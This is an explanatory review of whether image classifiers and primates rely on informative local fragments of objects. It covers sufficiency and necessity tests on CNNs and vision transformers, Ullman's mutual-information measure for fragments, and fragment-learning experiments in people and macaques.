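# Do image classifiers rely on local fragments of objects? Fragment-only tests and their controls

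## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a fragment of an object?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "face", "car" or "horse". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of stacked layers of simple, connected arithmetic units. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of these connections using images that people have labeled. ImageNet, the collection that most research in this area uses, holds about 1.2 million color photographs in 1,000 categories. For a new picture, the network gives each category a score between 0 and 1. The category with the highest score becomes the label, and researchers call that score the network's confidence.

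Developers judge a classifier mainly by its whole-image accuracy, the share of complete, unaltered test images that it labels correctly. This does not measure which part of each image led to the label. A photograph of a face includes eyes, a mouth, skin, hair, an outline and usually some background, and a network could in principle arrive at "face" from any of these. People can often name an object from one small piece of it. Experiments can test whether trained networks depend on such pieces in the same way, but only once "depend" is clearly defined.

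### Two kinds of network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a number at every position, and the number is high where the local pixels match the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those numbers. After the last convolutional layer, the network typically averages each filter's numbers over all positions and turns the averages into category scores.

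A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and designers can control how much. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) built CNNs whose last-layer units had receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide. If a face fills the image, an 11-pixel receptive field covers at most the corner of an eye, and only a unit with a much wider field can respond to an eye and a mouth together.

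A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into a grid of square patches, for example 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It then updates the description of each patch using the descriptions of the others, a step called self-attention. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect one another from the first layer on, but the design doesn't guarantee that a trained transformer makes much use of this.

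### Fragment, texture and configuration

Take a classifier that has learned to label faces. At least three sorts of evidence could carry its decision.

A fragment is a small connected piece cut from the image of an object, such as the region around one eye, with the lid, iris and a bit of brow. Texture is the surface pattern, which on a face means the pattern of skin and hair. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) defines texture by repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Squares cut from different parts of a cheek have much the same texture, but a square shows an eye only if it is cut from the right place.

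Configuration is the spatial arrangement of an object's parts. Moving the mouth to the forehead keeps every fragment of a face but changes its configuration. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier that labels both correctly must be using the arrangement, since nothing else differs. People plainly use arrangement when they look at faces, but they do so less well when the face is upside down. In the Thatcher effect, the eyes or mouth of a portrait are turned upside down, and viewers notice the change far less when the whole portrait is upside down as well.

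These three kinds of evidence overlap. A tiny fragment is hardly more than texture, and a large one contains some configuration of its own (the brow sits above the eye). Burgert and colleagues similarly describe their own categories as continuous and interdependent. A network can also use different evidence for different objects. When Farahat and colleagues shuffled the positions of features inside their small-field CNNs, categories with a distinctive surface, such as zebra and brain coral, were affected least. Water towers and horse carts were among the most affected.

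### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose the classifier has labeled a photograph of a face correctly. An experimenter can now show it the eye region alone, with gray over everything else, or the whole photograph with gray over the eye region only. The fragment is sufficient if the classifier gives the right label from the fragment alone. It is necessary if the classifier fails when the fragment is gone and the rest of the image remains. Write $L(x)$ for the label of the whole image $x$, $x_F$ for the image in which only fragment $F$ keeps its pixels, and $x_{-F}$ for the image in which only $F$ loses them:

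$$F \text{ is sufficient if } L(x_F)=L(x), \qquad F \text{ is necessary if } L(x_{-F})\neq L(x).$$

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses these two conditions and also requires that no smaller part of the region meet them. It compares the network's outputs with the label the network gave the whole image, even if that label is wrong. For correctly labeled images, this is the same as comparing with the true label.

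Recovering the label is a weak test, because a network can give a fragment the same label as the full image with much less confidence. In one example, a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6 and a very small set of its pixels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule, under which the region must reach at least 90 percent of the network's confidence on the full image. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) notes that a region can pass a confidence threshold even when the network ranks another category higher, especially if the original confidence was low. So a claim that some fraction of an image "is enough" means little unless the reader knows which rule the experimenters applied.

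Shitole and colleagues divided each ImageNet validation image into 49 squares and searched for the smallest combinations that met the 90 percent rule for VGGNet, an older CNN. For 80 percent of the images, ten squares or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the area. This is good evidence that the network can label most images from a small part of them, but weaker evidence about fragments in the sense used here, because the squares in a combination need not touch.

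A fragment can be sufficient without being necessary, usually because the image contains redundant evidence. A classifier may answer "face" from the left eye alone and still do so when that eye is covered, because the right eye and the mouth are visible. Shitole and colleagues show a goldfinch in which three different regions each produce a confident "goldfinch". How common this is remains unclear from their figures. They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping sufficient regions per image, but their breakdown shows only one such region in 79 percent of images. By that breakdown, somewhat under a fifth of images had a second region that shared no square with the first. The search was not exhaustive, so the true share could be higher.

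Redundant fragments cannot be necessary if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of an image never overturns a label that a smaller uncovered part already produced. Kelly and Chockler show that for such a classifier, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If the two did not overlap, covering the necessary region would leave the sufficient one in view, and the label would survive. So if the left eye and the mouth are each sufficient, neither is necessary, and any necessary region must include part of both.

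Real image classifiers violate this assumption. Kelly and Chockler found a patch of a ladybug photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the figure's caption, 20 according to the text), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The model labels the complete photograph "ladybug" again. A fragment that is sufficient for a label on one background may therefore not be sufficient when a little more of its original surroundings is included.

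A fragment can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, the face classifier might switch to "helmet" when both eyes are covered, but label the eyes alone "dog" because they resemble a dog's. Whether a fragment is necessary also depends on the list of categories. When Kelly and Chockler masked a region around the muzzle of a colobus monkey, the ResNet-50 changed its label to "guenon", another monkey, so those pixels were necessary for "colobus". They would not have been necessary for the label if the list had a single category for monkeys.

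### Reliance

A classifier relies on a fragment if the fragment helps determine the classifier's output on the whole image. Sufficiency and necessity are separate kinds of evidence for reliance, but neither is the same as reliance.

A face classifier might use the outline of the head whenever it is visible. Shown only an eye region, it would fall back on the eye and still answer "face". The eye region would pass the sufficiency test, yet changing the eyes in a complete photograph would not alter the output, because the network ignores them when the whole face is present. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a related finding from earlier work, that information about an object's shape can persist in a network's middle layers without determining the final label. Reading information out of the layers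 is a different test from showing a lone fragment, but the finding gives the face example some indirect support.

In the opposite case, a classifier relies on many parts that each contribute a little, so no single part is sufficient or necessary for the label. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) looked for this pattern by starting from minimal sufficient combinations of image squares, deleting squares one at a time, and counting the reduced combinations that kept at least half of the full-image confidence. There were about 300 of these per image for a ResNet-50 and about 7,300 for the transformer Swin-T. The transformer's confidence falls gradually as parts are removed, while the ResNet behaves more like a logical OR over a few small combinations, any one of which is enough. ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, had about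 5,400, so the difference does not separate CNNs neatly from transformers.

A test that removes a fragment can also mislead when the classifier fails. Graying out part of a face creates a hole with sharp edges that no training image had, and the classifier may fail because of the hole rather than the missing fragment.

Reliance can also be measured by degree, as how much the output changes when the fragment changes, which might avoid these puzzles. Heatmap methods do a version of this by coloring each pixel according to how strongly a small change to it would move the score. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) object that a pixel can rank high on such a map even though the network could do without it, because the same information is elsewhere in the image.

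Larger alterations make a loss of accuracy harder to interpret, as a current dispute over texture shows. Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by how much accuracy fell after an alteration. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut each image into 36 squares and shuffled them. They concluded that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Jiang and colleagues reply that a drop in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much information about the category the alteration destroyed. They estimated the damage separately, from how well a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements still told the categories apart, and then compared alterations that did similar damage. In that comparison, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping the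 image. This doesn't settle the matter, since they replaced the shuffling with a milder distortion and since hand-designed measurements may miss information that a network uses. Their general point still holds, and it applies to fragments too. Covering the eyes lowers accuracy more than covering a cheek partly because the eyes carry more information about the category for any observer.

### The two questions

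Do trained networks depend on informative fragments as people do? And if they do, would whole-image accuracy show it?

A fragment is informative if seeing it in an image makes the object's category much easier to predict. Researchers measure this as mutual information, in bits. The idea belongs to an older approach to recognition that represents a category by a set of characteristic image pieces. *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018) traces this approach to work by Ullman and colleagues in 2002. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search for the smallest crops people can recognize, in which viewers see smaller and smaller pieces of a picture until recognition fails. A correct label from an eye region alone is weak evidence that a network relies on that region. The network also has to do better with the eye region than with a matched control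 fragment, which is similar in size and appearance but carries little information about the category.

Accuracy probably reveals little about which parts of an image a classifier uses. Ordinary photographs of faces contain eyes, skin and a normal arrangement of features, so a network that used only the eyes could score as well as one that used only the arrangement. Kelly and colleagues measured the smallest set of pixels that reproduced the original label in 15 networks and found averages from 5 to 25 percent of the image. One version of ConvNeXt needed 5 percent and one version of ViT needed about 16 percent, although their accuracies were nearly the same, at 89 and 88 percent.

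The answers matter in practice when something hides part of an object. A network that needs one particular fragment fails whenever a hand or a lamppost covers it, while a network that can use several alternative fragments, or that adds up many parts, may still classify the object correctly. Networks can differ enormously in how well they handle missing parts. Jiang, Khorram and Li cite a 2021 result in which half of each ImageNet image was removed at random, and the transformer DeiT-S still had 70 percent accuracy while a ResNet-50 had 0.1 percent.

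Knowing which parts of an image a classifier relies on helps people judge how far to trust it and predict what it will do. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), a network given only backgrounds, with the objects removed, chose the right category out of 1,000 for 14 percent of images, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Evidently, some images can be labeled correctly without any part of the object. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which people predicted a network's behavior on partly covered images. They were right 57 percent of the time on average, and 86 percent after seeing a diagram of several regions that were each enough for the network to classify the image. Ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference.

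Finally, many scientists use these networks as models of human vision, and justify this by showing that a network predicts human errors or brain activity. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) argues that such predictions can succeed for the wrong reason. Shape and texture are correlated in natural photographs, so a network that sorts objects by texture may still predict the responses of a brain that sorts them by shape. The paper cites work by Malhotra and Bowers in which much of the apparent match between networks and two visual areas of the brain came from the backgrounds of the pictures. To separate cues that normally occur together, an experimenter has to alter the images, and cutting out a single fragment is one of the simplest alterations.

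## How is the information carried by a fragment measured?

An eye in a picture makes it much more likely that the picture contains a face, while a patch of smooth gray hardly changes the odds. Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002) quantified this difference in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*. They wanted to know which pieces of an image a visual system should store to sort objects into categories. Later experiments on people and monkeys used their measure to choose fragments.

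### Entropy and mutual information

Let $C$ stand for whether an image contains an object of the category, say a face, and $F$ for whether the fragment is present in the image. Each is simply yes or no. The uncertainty about $C$ before anyone checks for the fragment is its entropy,

$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of each answer and the unit is the bit. If half of the images contain faces, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If 90 percent do, someone who always guesses "face" is usually right, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. It is zero when every image contains a face.

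Checking for the fragment sorts the images into a group that has it and a group that lacks it. Each group has an entropy of its own, and $H(C|F)$ is the average of the two, weighted by the size of the groups. The mutual information is the uncertainty that the check removes:

$$I(C,F) = H(C) - H(C|F).$$

The mutual information between a fragment and the class is zero if the fragment is equally common in faces and in everything else. It reaches its maximum, $H(C)$, if the fragment is present in every face and nowhere else, because the fragment then removes all uncertainty about the class.

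### Why medium-sized fragments win

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 of other things, which makes the entropy 1 bit. A medium-sized fragment, an eye with its brow, appears in 600 of the faces and 50 of the other pictures. Of the 650 images with the fragment, 92 percent are faces, which leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty. Of the 1,350 images without it, 30 percent are faces, which leaves 0.88 bits. The weighted average is 0.72 bits, so the fragment carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

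The table compares this fragment with a smaller one (a short dark arc from an eyebrow) and a larger one (most of one person's face). All the frequencies are invented.

| Fragment | Present in faces | Present in non-faces | Chance of a face if present | Chance of a face if absent | Mutual information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0.09 bits | 0.58 |
| Medium | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% | 0.28 bits | 3.58 |
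| Large | 10% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0.05 bits | no finite value |

The small fragment, a dark arc, appears in nearly every face but also in most other pictures, so finding it barely changes the probability that an image shows a face. Finding the large fragment establishes that the image shows a face, but 90 percent of faces lack it, and an image without it is still almost as likely as not to show a face. The medium fragment carries more information than either because it is fairly common in faces and rare elsewhere. Ullman, Sali and Vidal-Naquet (2001), in *A Fragment-Based Approach to Object Representation and Classification*, explain the advantage of intermediate size in the same way, using a single eyebrow as the small example and a template of one individual's face as the large one.

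The last column of the table gives a different quantity, the fragment's weight:

$$w = \log_2 \frac{P(F|C)}{P(F|\text{not } C)}.$$

The weight measures how strongly a fragment indicates the category when it is found. The medium fragment is 12 times as common in faces as in other pictures, so its weight is the base-2 logarithm of 12, or 3.58. For the large fragment, the ratio has a denominator of zero because the fragment never appears in non-faces. If it appeared in one non-face out of 1,000, its weight would be 6.64, by far the highest of the three, but its mutual information would still be the lowest. The two measures rank the fragments differently because the weight concerns only the images that contain the fragment, while mutual information also depends on how many images do. Ullman and his coauthors therefore use mutual information to decide which fragments to keep, and the weight to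 decide how much each one counts when it appears.

Unlike the weight, mutual information also depends on how common the category is. If only 5 percent of images contained faces, the same three fragments would carry about 0.016, 0.073 and 0.022 bits. The medium one would still carry the most, but the large one would now carry more than the small one. Ullman and colleagues assumed 5 percent, and report that the choice made little difference to which fragments they selected. It does affect how to read their figures, since at 5 percent the total uncertainty is only 0.29 bits. Their best face fragment carried 0.20 bits, about 70 percent of that total, and had a weight of 6.5. Together these figures imply that it was present in close to 90 percent of the training faces and about 1 percent of the other images.

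### Searching for the fragments

The training set contained 138 roughly frontal face images, 40 side views of cars, and a mix of landscapes, fruits and toys that served as non-members. The program cut more than 10,000 rectangular sub-images from the training pictures, at many positions and sizes, then searched for each one in every picture.

One person's eye will never exactly match a photograph of someone else, so the program needs a rule for what counts as a match. Ullman and colleagues scored similarity by comparing the direction and steepness of brightness changes, and counted the fragment as present if any part of the image scored above a threshold. For each fragment, they chose the threshold that gave the highest mutual information. They then refined the promising fragments by trying versions with half to twice the original area and at 20 levels of resolution.

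Simply keeping the candidates with the highest scores would produce a poor set. If the best fragment is a left eye, the runners-up will include the same eye shifted by a pixel or two, and these add nothing once the program has checked for the original. The program therefore took the best fragment first, and then repeatedly added the candidate that contributed most beyond those already chosen. Vidal-Naquet and Ullman (2003), in *Object Recognition with Informative Features and Linear Classification*, later used the same principle to detect cars. In the notation of Vidal-Naquet and Ullman, with $S$ for the fragments already chosen and $P$ for the remaining pool, the next fragment is

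$$\arg\max_{F_i \in P}\; \min_{F_j \in S}\; \big[\, I(F_i, F_j; C) - I(F_j; C) \,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the information that candidate $F_i$ adds to one chosen fragment $F_j$. The program computes it for every chosen fragment and takes the smallest value as the candidate's score, so a candidate that duplicates any chosen fragment scores close to zero. The program then adds the candidate with the highest score to the set.

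Once the eye fragment in the invented example has been chosen, a near copy of it adds almost no information. A mouth fragment can add more. If it is also present in 60 percent of faces and 5 percent of other pictures, and its presence is independent of the eye fragment's within each group, it carries 0.28 bits alone but adds about 0.20 bits, because the eye fragment has already removed some of the uncertainty.

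This rule is a shortcut, because a candidate might add information to each chosen fragment taken singly yet add nothing to all of them together. Measuring what it adds to the whole set would require the frequency of every combination of fragments, and eight fragments have 256 combinations, too many to estimate from 138 faces. The search was also partly manual. After the first eight face fragments, the researchers marked regions such as the hairline by hand, and the program looked for further fragments inside them.

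### From fragments to a decision

The finished face detector had 48 fragments and the car detector 28. The researchers grouped the fragments into types, so that all the hairline fragments, for example, formed one type. To classify a new image, the detector takes the highest-weighted fragment that it finds of each type, adds up these weights, and answers "face" if the sum passes a threshold $\theta$:

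$$\sum_k \max_i \, w_{ik} F_{ik} > \theta.$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is 1 if the image contains the $i$-th fragment of type $k$, and 0 otherwise. Taking only one fragment per type prevents ten similar hairline fragments from counting ten times.

Adding the logarithms of ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. If an eye and a mouth are each 12 times as common in faces as elsewhere, the two together are taken to be 144 times as common. This is correct only if the fragments occur independently within each group, which real eyes and mouths presumably do not. The error seems to have been small in practice, since a more complex rule that accounted for correlations between pairs of fragments improved car detection only slightly.

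A missing fragment can also be evidence. Finding the small fragment in the table raises the chance of a face from 50 to 60 percent, but failing to find it lowers the chance to 20 percent. The published method accounts for this by using the difference between the weight for a fragment's presence and a corresponding weight for its absence.

Ullman and colleagues set the detector's threshold at the lowest value that produced no false alarms on a set of images without faces. They then tested the detector on 200 new faces and 200 new non-faces. It found 97 percent of the faces and raised false alarms on 2.1 percent of the non-faces. It also found faces in paintings that looked quite unlike the training photographs.

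The sum has no term for the fragments' relative positions, although the program searches for them within a limited region. Even so, the detector's response fell steadily as the researchers cut faces into 4, 16 and 64 pieces and shuffled them. The cuts destroyed many of the larger fragments, and overlapping fragments of different sizes fit together in only a few ways. A classifier can therefore be sensitive to configuration without representing it separately, which makes it harder to infer how a network works from its responses to shuffled images.

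### The evidence for intermediate size

The invented example shows that medium-sized fragments can carry the most information. To test this in real images, Ullman and colleagues varied the size of fragments centered on the same spot and recalculated the mutual information each time. The mutual information typically peaked at an intermediate size, with the median peak at 11 percent of the object's size. The best size varied widely between fragments, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

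Resolution had a similar effect. A sharp image of a whole face matches hardly any other faces, but a blurred one matches many faces and still few other things, so a large fragment can be informative if it is coarse enough. All the car fragments the program selected came from images of only 20 by 40 pixels. The paper therefore uses "intermediate complexity" to mean either a medium-sized piece at full resolution or a larger piece at reduced resolution.

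A separate comparison used a new set of images to test detectors built from fragments of different sizes. The small fragments covered 4 percent of the average face and the large ones 33 percent.

| Fragments | Faces detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4% of face area) | 97% | 30.4% |
| Intermediate, chosen for information | 95.6% | 0% |
| Large (33% of face area) | 39% | 0% |

As the invented example suggests, small fragments detect the faces but also give false alarms on nearly a third of the images without faces. Large fragments never give false alarms, but they miss most of the faces.

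The comparison varied more than fragment size, though. The program could choose the size of each intermediate fragment, but it had to use one size for all the small fragments and another for all the large ones, and to space them on a regular grid. Some of the intermediate fragments' advantage may come from this freedom. A test using a grid of medium-sized fragments, all of one size, would have separated the effect of size from the effect of this freedom, but the paper reports no such test. Still, a gap between 39 and 95.6 percent is hard to attribute to the grid alone.

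In another test, the researchers approximated new faces both with the most similar complete face in their collection and with a patchwork of the best-matching fragments from the same collection. Eight human observers judged the patchworks markedly better. A patchwork can take the hairline from one person and the eyes from another, whereas a single stored face has to match the new one everywhere.

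The same paper reports an early result on neural networks: classification "improved markedly" when the researchers replaced the learned features in a network's first layer with informative fragments. They suggested that training had stopped at a set of features that small adjustments could not improve, although better ones existed. The paper gives no figures for this, and the networks of 2002 were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what modern networks learn. It does show that a trained network can fail to learn highly informative fragments.

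### The same fragment in different tasks

A fragment's mutual information depends on the classification task. An eye fragment separates human faces from cars very well, but it separates them from dogs much less well, because dogs also have eyes and a loose matching rule will accept many of them.

The information a fragment carries depends on which classes it is used to distinguish. In *Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories in Non-Human Primates*, Kromrey, Maestri and colleagues (2010) created three classes of artificial objects, X, Y and Z, for experiments on category learning. They cut 20 fragments from objects of class X, choosing ones that distinguished X from Z almost perfectly. Each fragment carried 0.99 bits out of a possible 1 for that task. For telling X from Y, the same 20 fragments carried 0.33 bits on average, and the least informative carried 0.17.

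This makes it possible to find a matched control fragment that has plenty of visual detail and is useful for some other task, but not for the one being tested. It also means that a fragment can be called informative only relative to stated alternatives. Ullman and colleagues compared faces with landscapes, fruits and toys, few of which have anything like an eye. A network trained on ImageNet has to separate each category from 999 others, many of them animals, so a fragment's score against fruit would be a poor guide to its value there.

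### What the number depends on

The choice of images affects the result in other ways too. *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments* describes an experiment in which people recognized artificial objects from fragments under changing light. Their performance closely followed mutual information, as long as the calculation accounted for the changes in lighting.

Small image collections can also inflate the scores. A program that tries thousands of candidate fragments on a few dozen images will find some that separate those images well by luck. Kromrey and colleagues selected their fragments using 20 images from each class, with several hundred candidates per image, so a fragment that scores 0.99 or 1.0 on those images may score somewhat lower on the class as a whole. Testing the chosen fragments on new images would show how much their scores drop.

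The matching rule and the threshold matter just as much. The three rows of the first table could describe the same eye fragment under three thresholds. With a loose threshold, the program finds it in 90 percent of faces and 60 percent of other pictures. With a very strict one, it finds it in 10 percent of faces and nowhere else. The fragment's information would be 0.09 bits under the loose threshold, 0.28 under the middle one and 0.05 under the strict one. Choosing the best threshold for each fragment makes the comparison between fragments fair, but a person or a network may apply a different standard of similarity. Ullman and colleagues tried two other matching rules and obtained similar classification results. This is reassuring about their detector, but the scores of individual fragments may still have changed.

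Mutual information is also an imperfect guide to what a viewer can infer in a fragment-only test. It averages over images with and without the fragment, but the viewer always sees the fragment. The viewer's answer should therefore depend on the probability of a face given that the fragment is present, which is determined by the weight and the starting odds. The large fragment in the table carries only 0.05 bits because it is so rare, yet anyone shown it should answer "face". An experimenter who chose control fragments only for low mutual information could pick an unmistakable piece of one unusual face. It is safer to choose fragments that also have a weight near zero.

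### Available information and human performance

Even when measured perfectly, a fragment's information is only what an ideal observer who knows all the frequencies could get from it. Actual observers may use less. Kromrey and colleagues tested two monkeys that had learned to tell X from Y using whole objects. The monkeys performed at chance with every control fragment, including several that carried 0.4 bits or more for that task.

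In *Mutual Information of Image Fragments Predicts Categorization in Humans*, Harel, Ullman and colleagues (2007) found that people tended to categorize fragments better when the fragments had higher mutual information. Mutual information also correlated with the size of an electrical potential over the back part of the temporal lobe, which peaked about 270 milliseconds after the fragment appeared. Harel and colleagues conclude that informative fragments of intermediate complexity serve as features for categorization in human vision. The correlation supports the narrower claim that people can use such fragments when they see nothing else, but leaves open whether they rely on them when the whole object is in view. A fragment's weight may also explain part of the effect, because weight and mutual information often rise together. Among the eight best face fragments of Ullman and colleagues,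 the four with the most information also had the four highest weights.

Balas, Harel and colleagues (2019) later repeated part of this work with children as well as adults in *Neural Sensitivity to Mutual Information in Intermediate-Complexity Face Features Changes during Childhood*. Participants saw each fragment for half a second and judged whether it came from a face or a car. They were more accurate with highly informative fragments than with those of medium or low information, and this advantage did not differ reliably between age groups or between faces and cars.

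The electrical results were less consistent. In adults, the potential near 270 milliseconds again increased with the information in face fragments, but it did not increase with the information in car fragments, as it had in the 2007 experiment. Children between 5 and 10 showed no such potential. The behavioral advantage of informative fragments therefore seems more reliable than its link to this brain signal, and it probably does not depend on the signal.

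Observers also differ in what they know. Harel, Ullman and colleagues (2011), in *Basic-Level Categorization of Intermediate Complexity Fragments*, gave car experts and novices fragments of cars, airplanes and faces that varied in mutual information, and report that expertise had an effect. A car fragment carries the same number of bits for every observer, so a difference between experts and novices must come from the observers.

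## Do people and monkeys learn informative fragments?

Faces and cars are poor material for studying how people learn to use fragments, because every adult has already seen thousands of both and experimenters don't know which ones. Someone who recognizes a face from one eye may have learned to do so while learning the category, or much later, from often seeing faces partly hidden by scarves and masks. Hegdé, Bart and Kersten (2008), in *Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories*, avoided this problem by teaching people categories that nobody had seen before.

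### Teaching people new categories

The experiment used "digital embryos", computer-generated three-dimensional shapes that look natural but resemble no real object. A program creates classes of them by imitating evolution, a method called virtual phylogenesis. It starts from a single parent shape, which was a solid with 20 flat faces in *Digital embryos*, a later study of pigeons. Each child begins as a copy of its parent and then develops its own random differences. The experimenter lets only some of the children have descendants, and the children of one parent form a class.

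No two embryos are identical, even within a class, so a learner has to discover which differences separate the classes and which are only individual variation. The differences arise at random, so nobody has deliberately given one of the classes a fragment that identifies it. In earlier studies of category learning, how the objects were made often depended on the rule for sorting them.

Hegdé and his coauthors used only whole objects to train people to distinguish two classes, then tested them on single fragments. Each test display contained a fragment and two whole objects, and participants had unlimited time to decide which object belonged to the same class as the fragment. They succeeded with every informative fragment and with none of the comparable uninformative ones.

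The participants in the main experiments must have learned something about these particular classes that they could apply to a fragment. If they had just been choosing whichever of the two objects on the screen looked more like the fragment, people who had not learned the classes could have done the same. The researchers gave the test to six such people, and all performed at chance, although each had taken part in one of the main experiments and knew the procedure. Training people on similar classes that had nothing to do with the test did not help either.

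### Repeating the experiment with monkeys

Kromrey and colleagues, including Hegdé and Bart, repeated the experiment with two adult male macaques. They wanted to show that monkeys behave like people in this task, so that later studies could record from neurons while the animals learned. Both monkeys had already practiced the task with unrelated classes, so they had only the new categories to learn.

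In each trial, the monkey had to keep its eyes on a small cross in the center of the screen. An object appeared off to one side for 400 milliseconds. After a blank period of the same length, a second object appeared for 400 milliseconds. After another blank period, the cross disappeared, and the monkey looked toward a target to indicate whether the two objects belonged to the same class. A correct answer earned a drop of liquid food, and a wrong one produced a beep.

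During training, both objects were whole. The monkeys started at chance and learned to distinguish class X from class Y in 38 and 42 minutes. Other classes took up to several weeks. Each monkey trained until it was reliably above 75 percent correct and had stopped improving over four blocks of 50 trials.

In the test, a light gray screen covered the first object, leaving a single fragment visible through a hole. The fragment was 50 pixels square, about a fifth of the object's width. The second object was shown whole, and the monkey again had to judge whether the two objects belonged to the same class. Each monkey saw each fragment 240 times over two or more days.

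The researchers used 60 fragments in Experiment 1, all cut from objects of class X. They divided them into three sets of 20:

- Main fragments were highly informative for distinguishing X from Y, the task that the monkeys had learned.
- Control fragments were useful mainly for distinguishing X from a third class, Z, which the monkeys never saw during this experiment.
- IPControl fragments carried little information about X versus Y, and came from places that an interest point detector had marked. This is a standard program that finds corners, crossings and other spots with a lot of visual detail.

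Kromrey and colleagues needed two control sets because a program that simply picks the least informative fragments returns many patches of almost uniform gray, and a monkey's failure to classify those would be unsurprising. The Control fragments avoid this problem, but they must be useful for another task, which excludes detailed fragments that are useless for both tasks. The IPControl set can include such fragments, but it may also include meaningless noise. The researchers also removed fragments that looked too similar to those already selected.

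Experiment 2 used the same monkeys and the same three classes, but the monkeys now had to distinguish Z from X. All fragments came from Z, and the Control fragments were the ones that distinguished Z from Y. The table gives the fragments' mean information for the task the monkeys performed, with the range in parentheses.

| Fragments | Experiment 1 (X or Y) | Experiment 2 (Z or X) | Monkeys' performance |
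|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.0 bit (all 1.0) | 0.99 bits (all 0.99) | Above chance with every fragment |
| Control | 0.33 bits (0.17–0.48) | 0.61 bits (0.24–0.68) | At chance |
| IPControl | 0.11 bits (0.06–0.17) | Printed as 0.009 bits (0.05–0.13) | At chance |

The last mean must be a mistake, since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value. The intended figure was probably 0.09, the middle of the range. The table also assigns the Experiment 2 fragments to class X, while the text and captions give class Z. Neither error affects the result, because the IPControl fragments carried little information either way. The Control figures matter more, because in Experiment 2 these supposedly uninformative fragments carried on average more than half of the available bit.

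The monkeys performed about as well with each Main fragment as with whole objects. The training did not require them to learn fragments, because no training object was ever partly hidden and whole objects were enough to separate the classes. Kromrey and colleagues conclude that monkeys, like people, pick up informative fragments incidentally while learning a category.

This conclusion seems right for these classes, but they were unusually favorable to fragments. Because one Main fragment carries a full bit, a monkey could solve almost the whole task by learning it alone. Natural categories rarely have such an informative fragment, and even the best face fragment that Ullman and colleagues found carried well under one bit.

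### Did the monkeys learn fragments or whole objects?

A monkey can pass the test without having stored any fragments. It might remember whole objects, compare the visible piece with each, and answer according to the best match. Kromrey and colleagues recognized that the earlier human study had not ruled this out, and argued that their Control fragments did.

Some Control fragments still carried information about the objects. Seven of the 20 in Experiment 1 carried at least 0.4 bits about X versus Y, and 17 of the 20 in Experiment 2 carried at least 0.5 bits about Z versus X. The authors argue that a monkey that remembered whole objects could have matched these fragments to them too, and should have done better than chance. The monkeys did not do better than chance, so the authors infer that they had learned only the useful fragments, not whole objects.

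We can calculate how much better than chance such a monkey should have been. Suppose two classes, X and Y, are equally common, and a fragment is present in every X object and in 40 percent of Y objects. The fragment carries about 0.4 bits, and an object that contains it has a 71 percent probability of being an X. At 0.61 bits, the average for Experiment 2, a fragment present in every object of its own class would appear in 20 percent of the other class, and the probability would be 83 percent. These are the lowest probabilities for fragments that carry this much information and are more common in their own class. If a fragment carries the same information but appears in fewer objects of its own class, the probability is higher.

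The experiment would very likely have detected an effect of that size. With 240 trials per fragment, a monkey needs only about 57 percent correct for a standard test to rule out guessing. A monkey that used just half the advantage of a 0.4-bit fragment would score about 60 percent and usually exceed that threshold. Too few trials alone therefore don't explain the null results, which make it unlikely that the monkeys were using the Control fragments as an ideal observer would.

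But an ideal observer is the wrong standard for a monkey that sees a small patch for 400 milliseconds at the side of its vision. A monkey that remembered whole objects but matched fragments to them imprecisely might succeed with Main fragments, which fit objects of one class much better than the other. It might still fail with Control fragments, because the difference in fit is too small for it to use, even though an ideal observer could.

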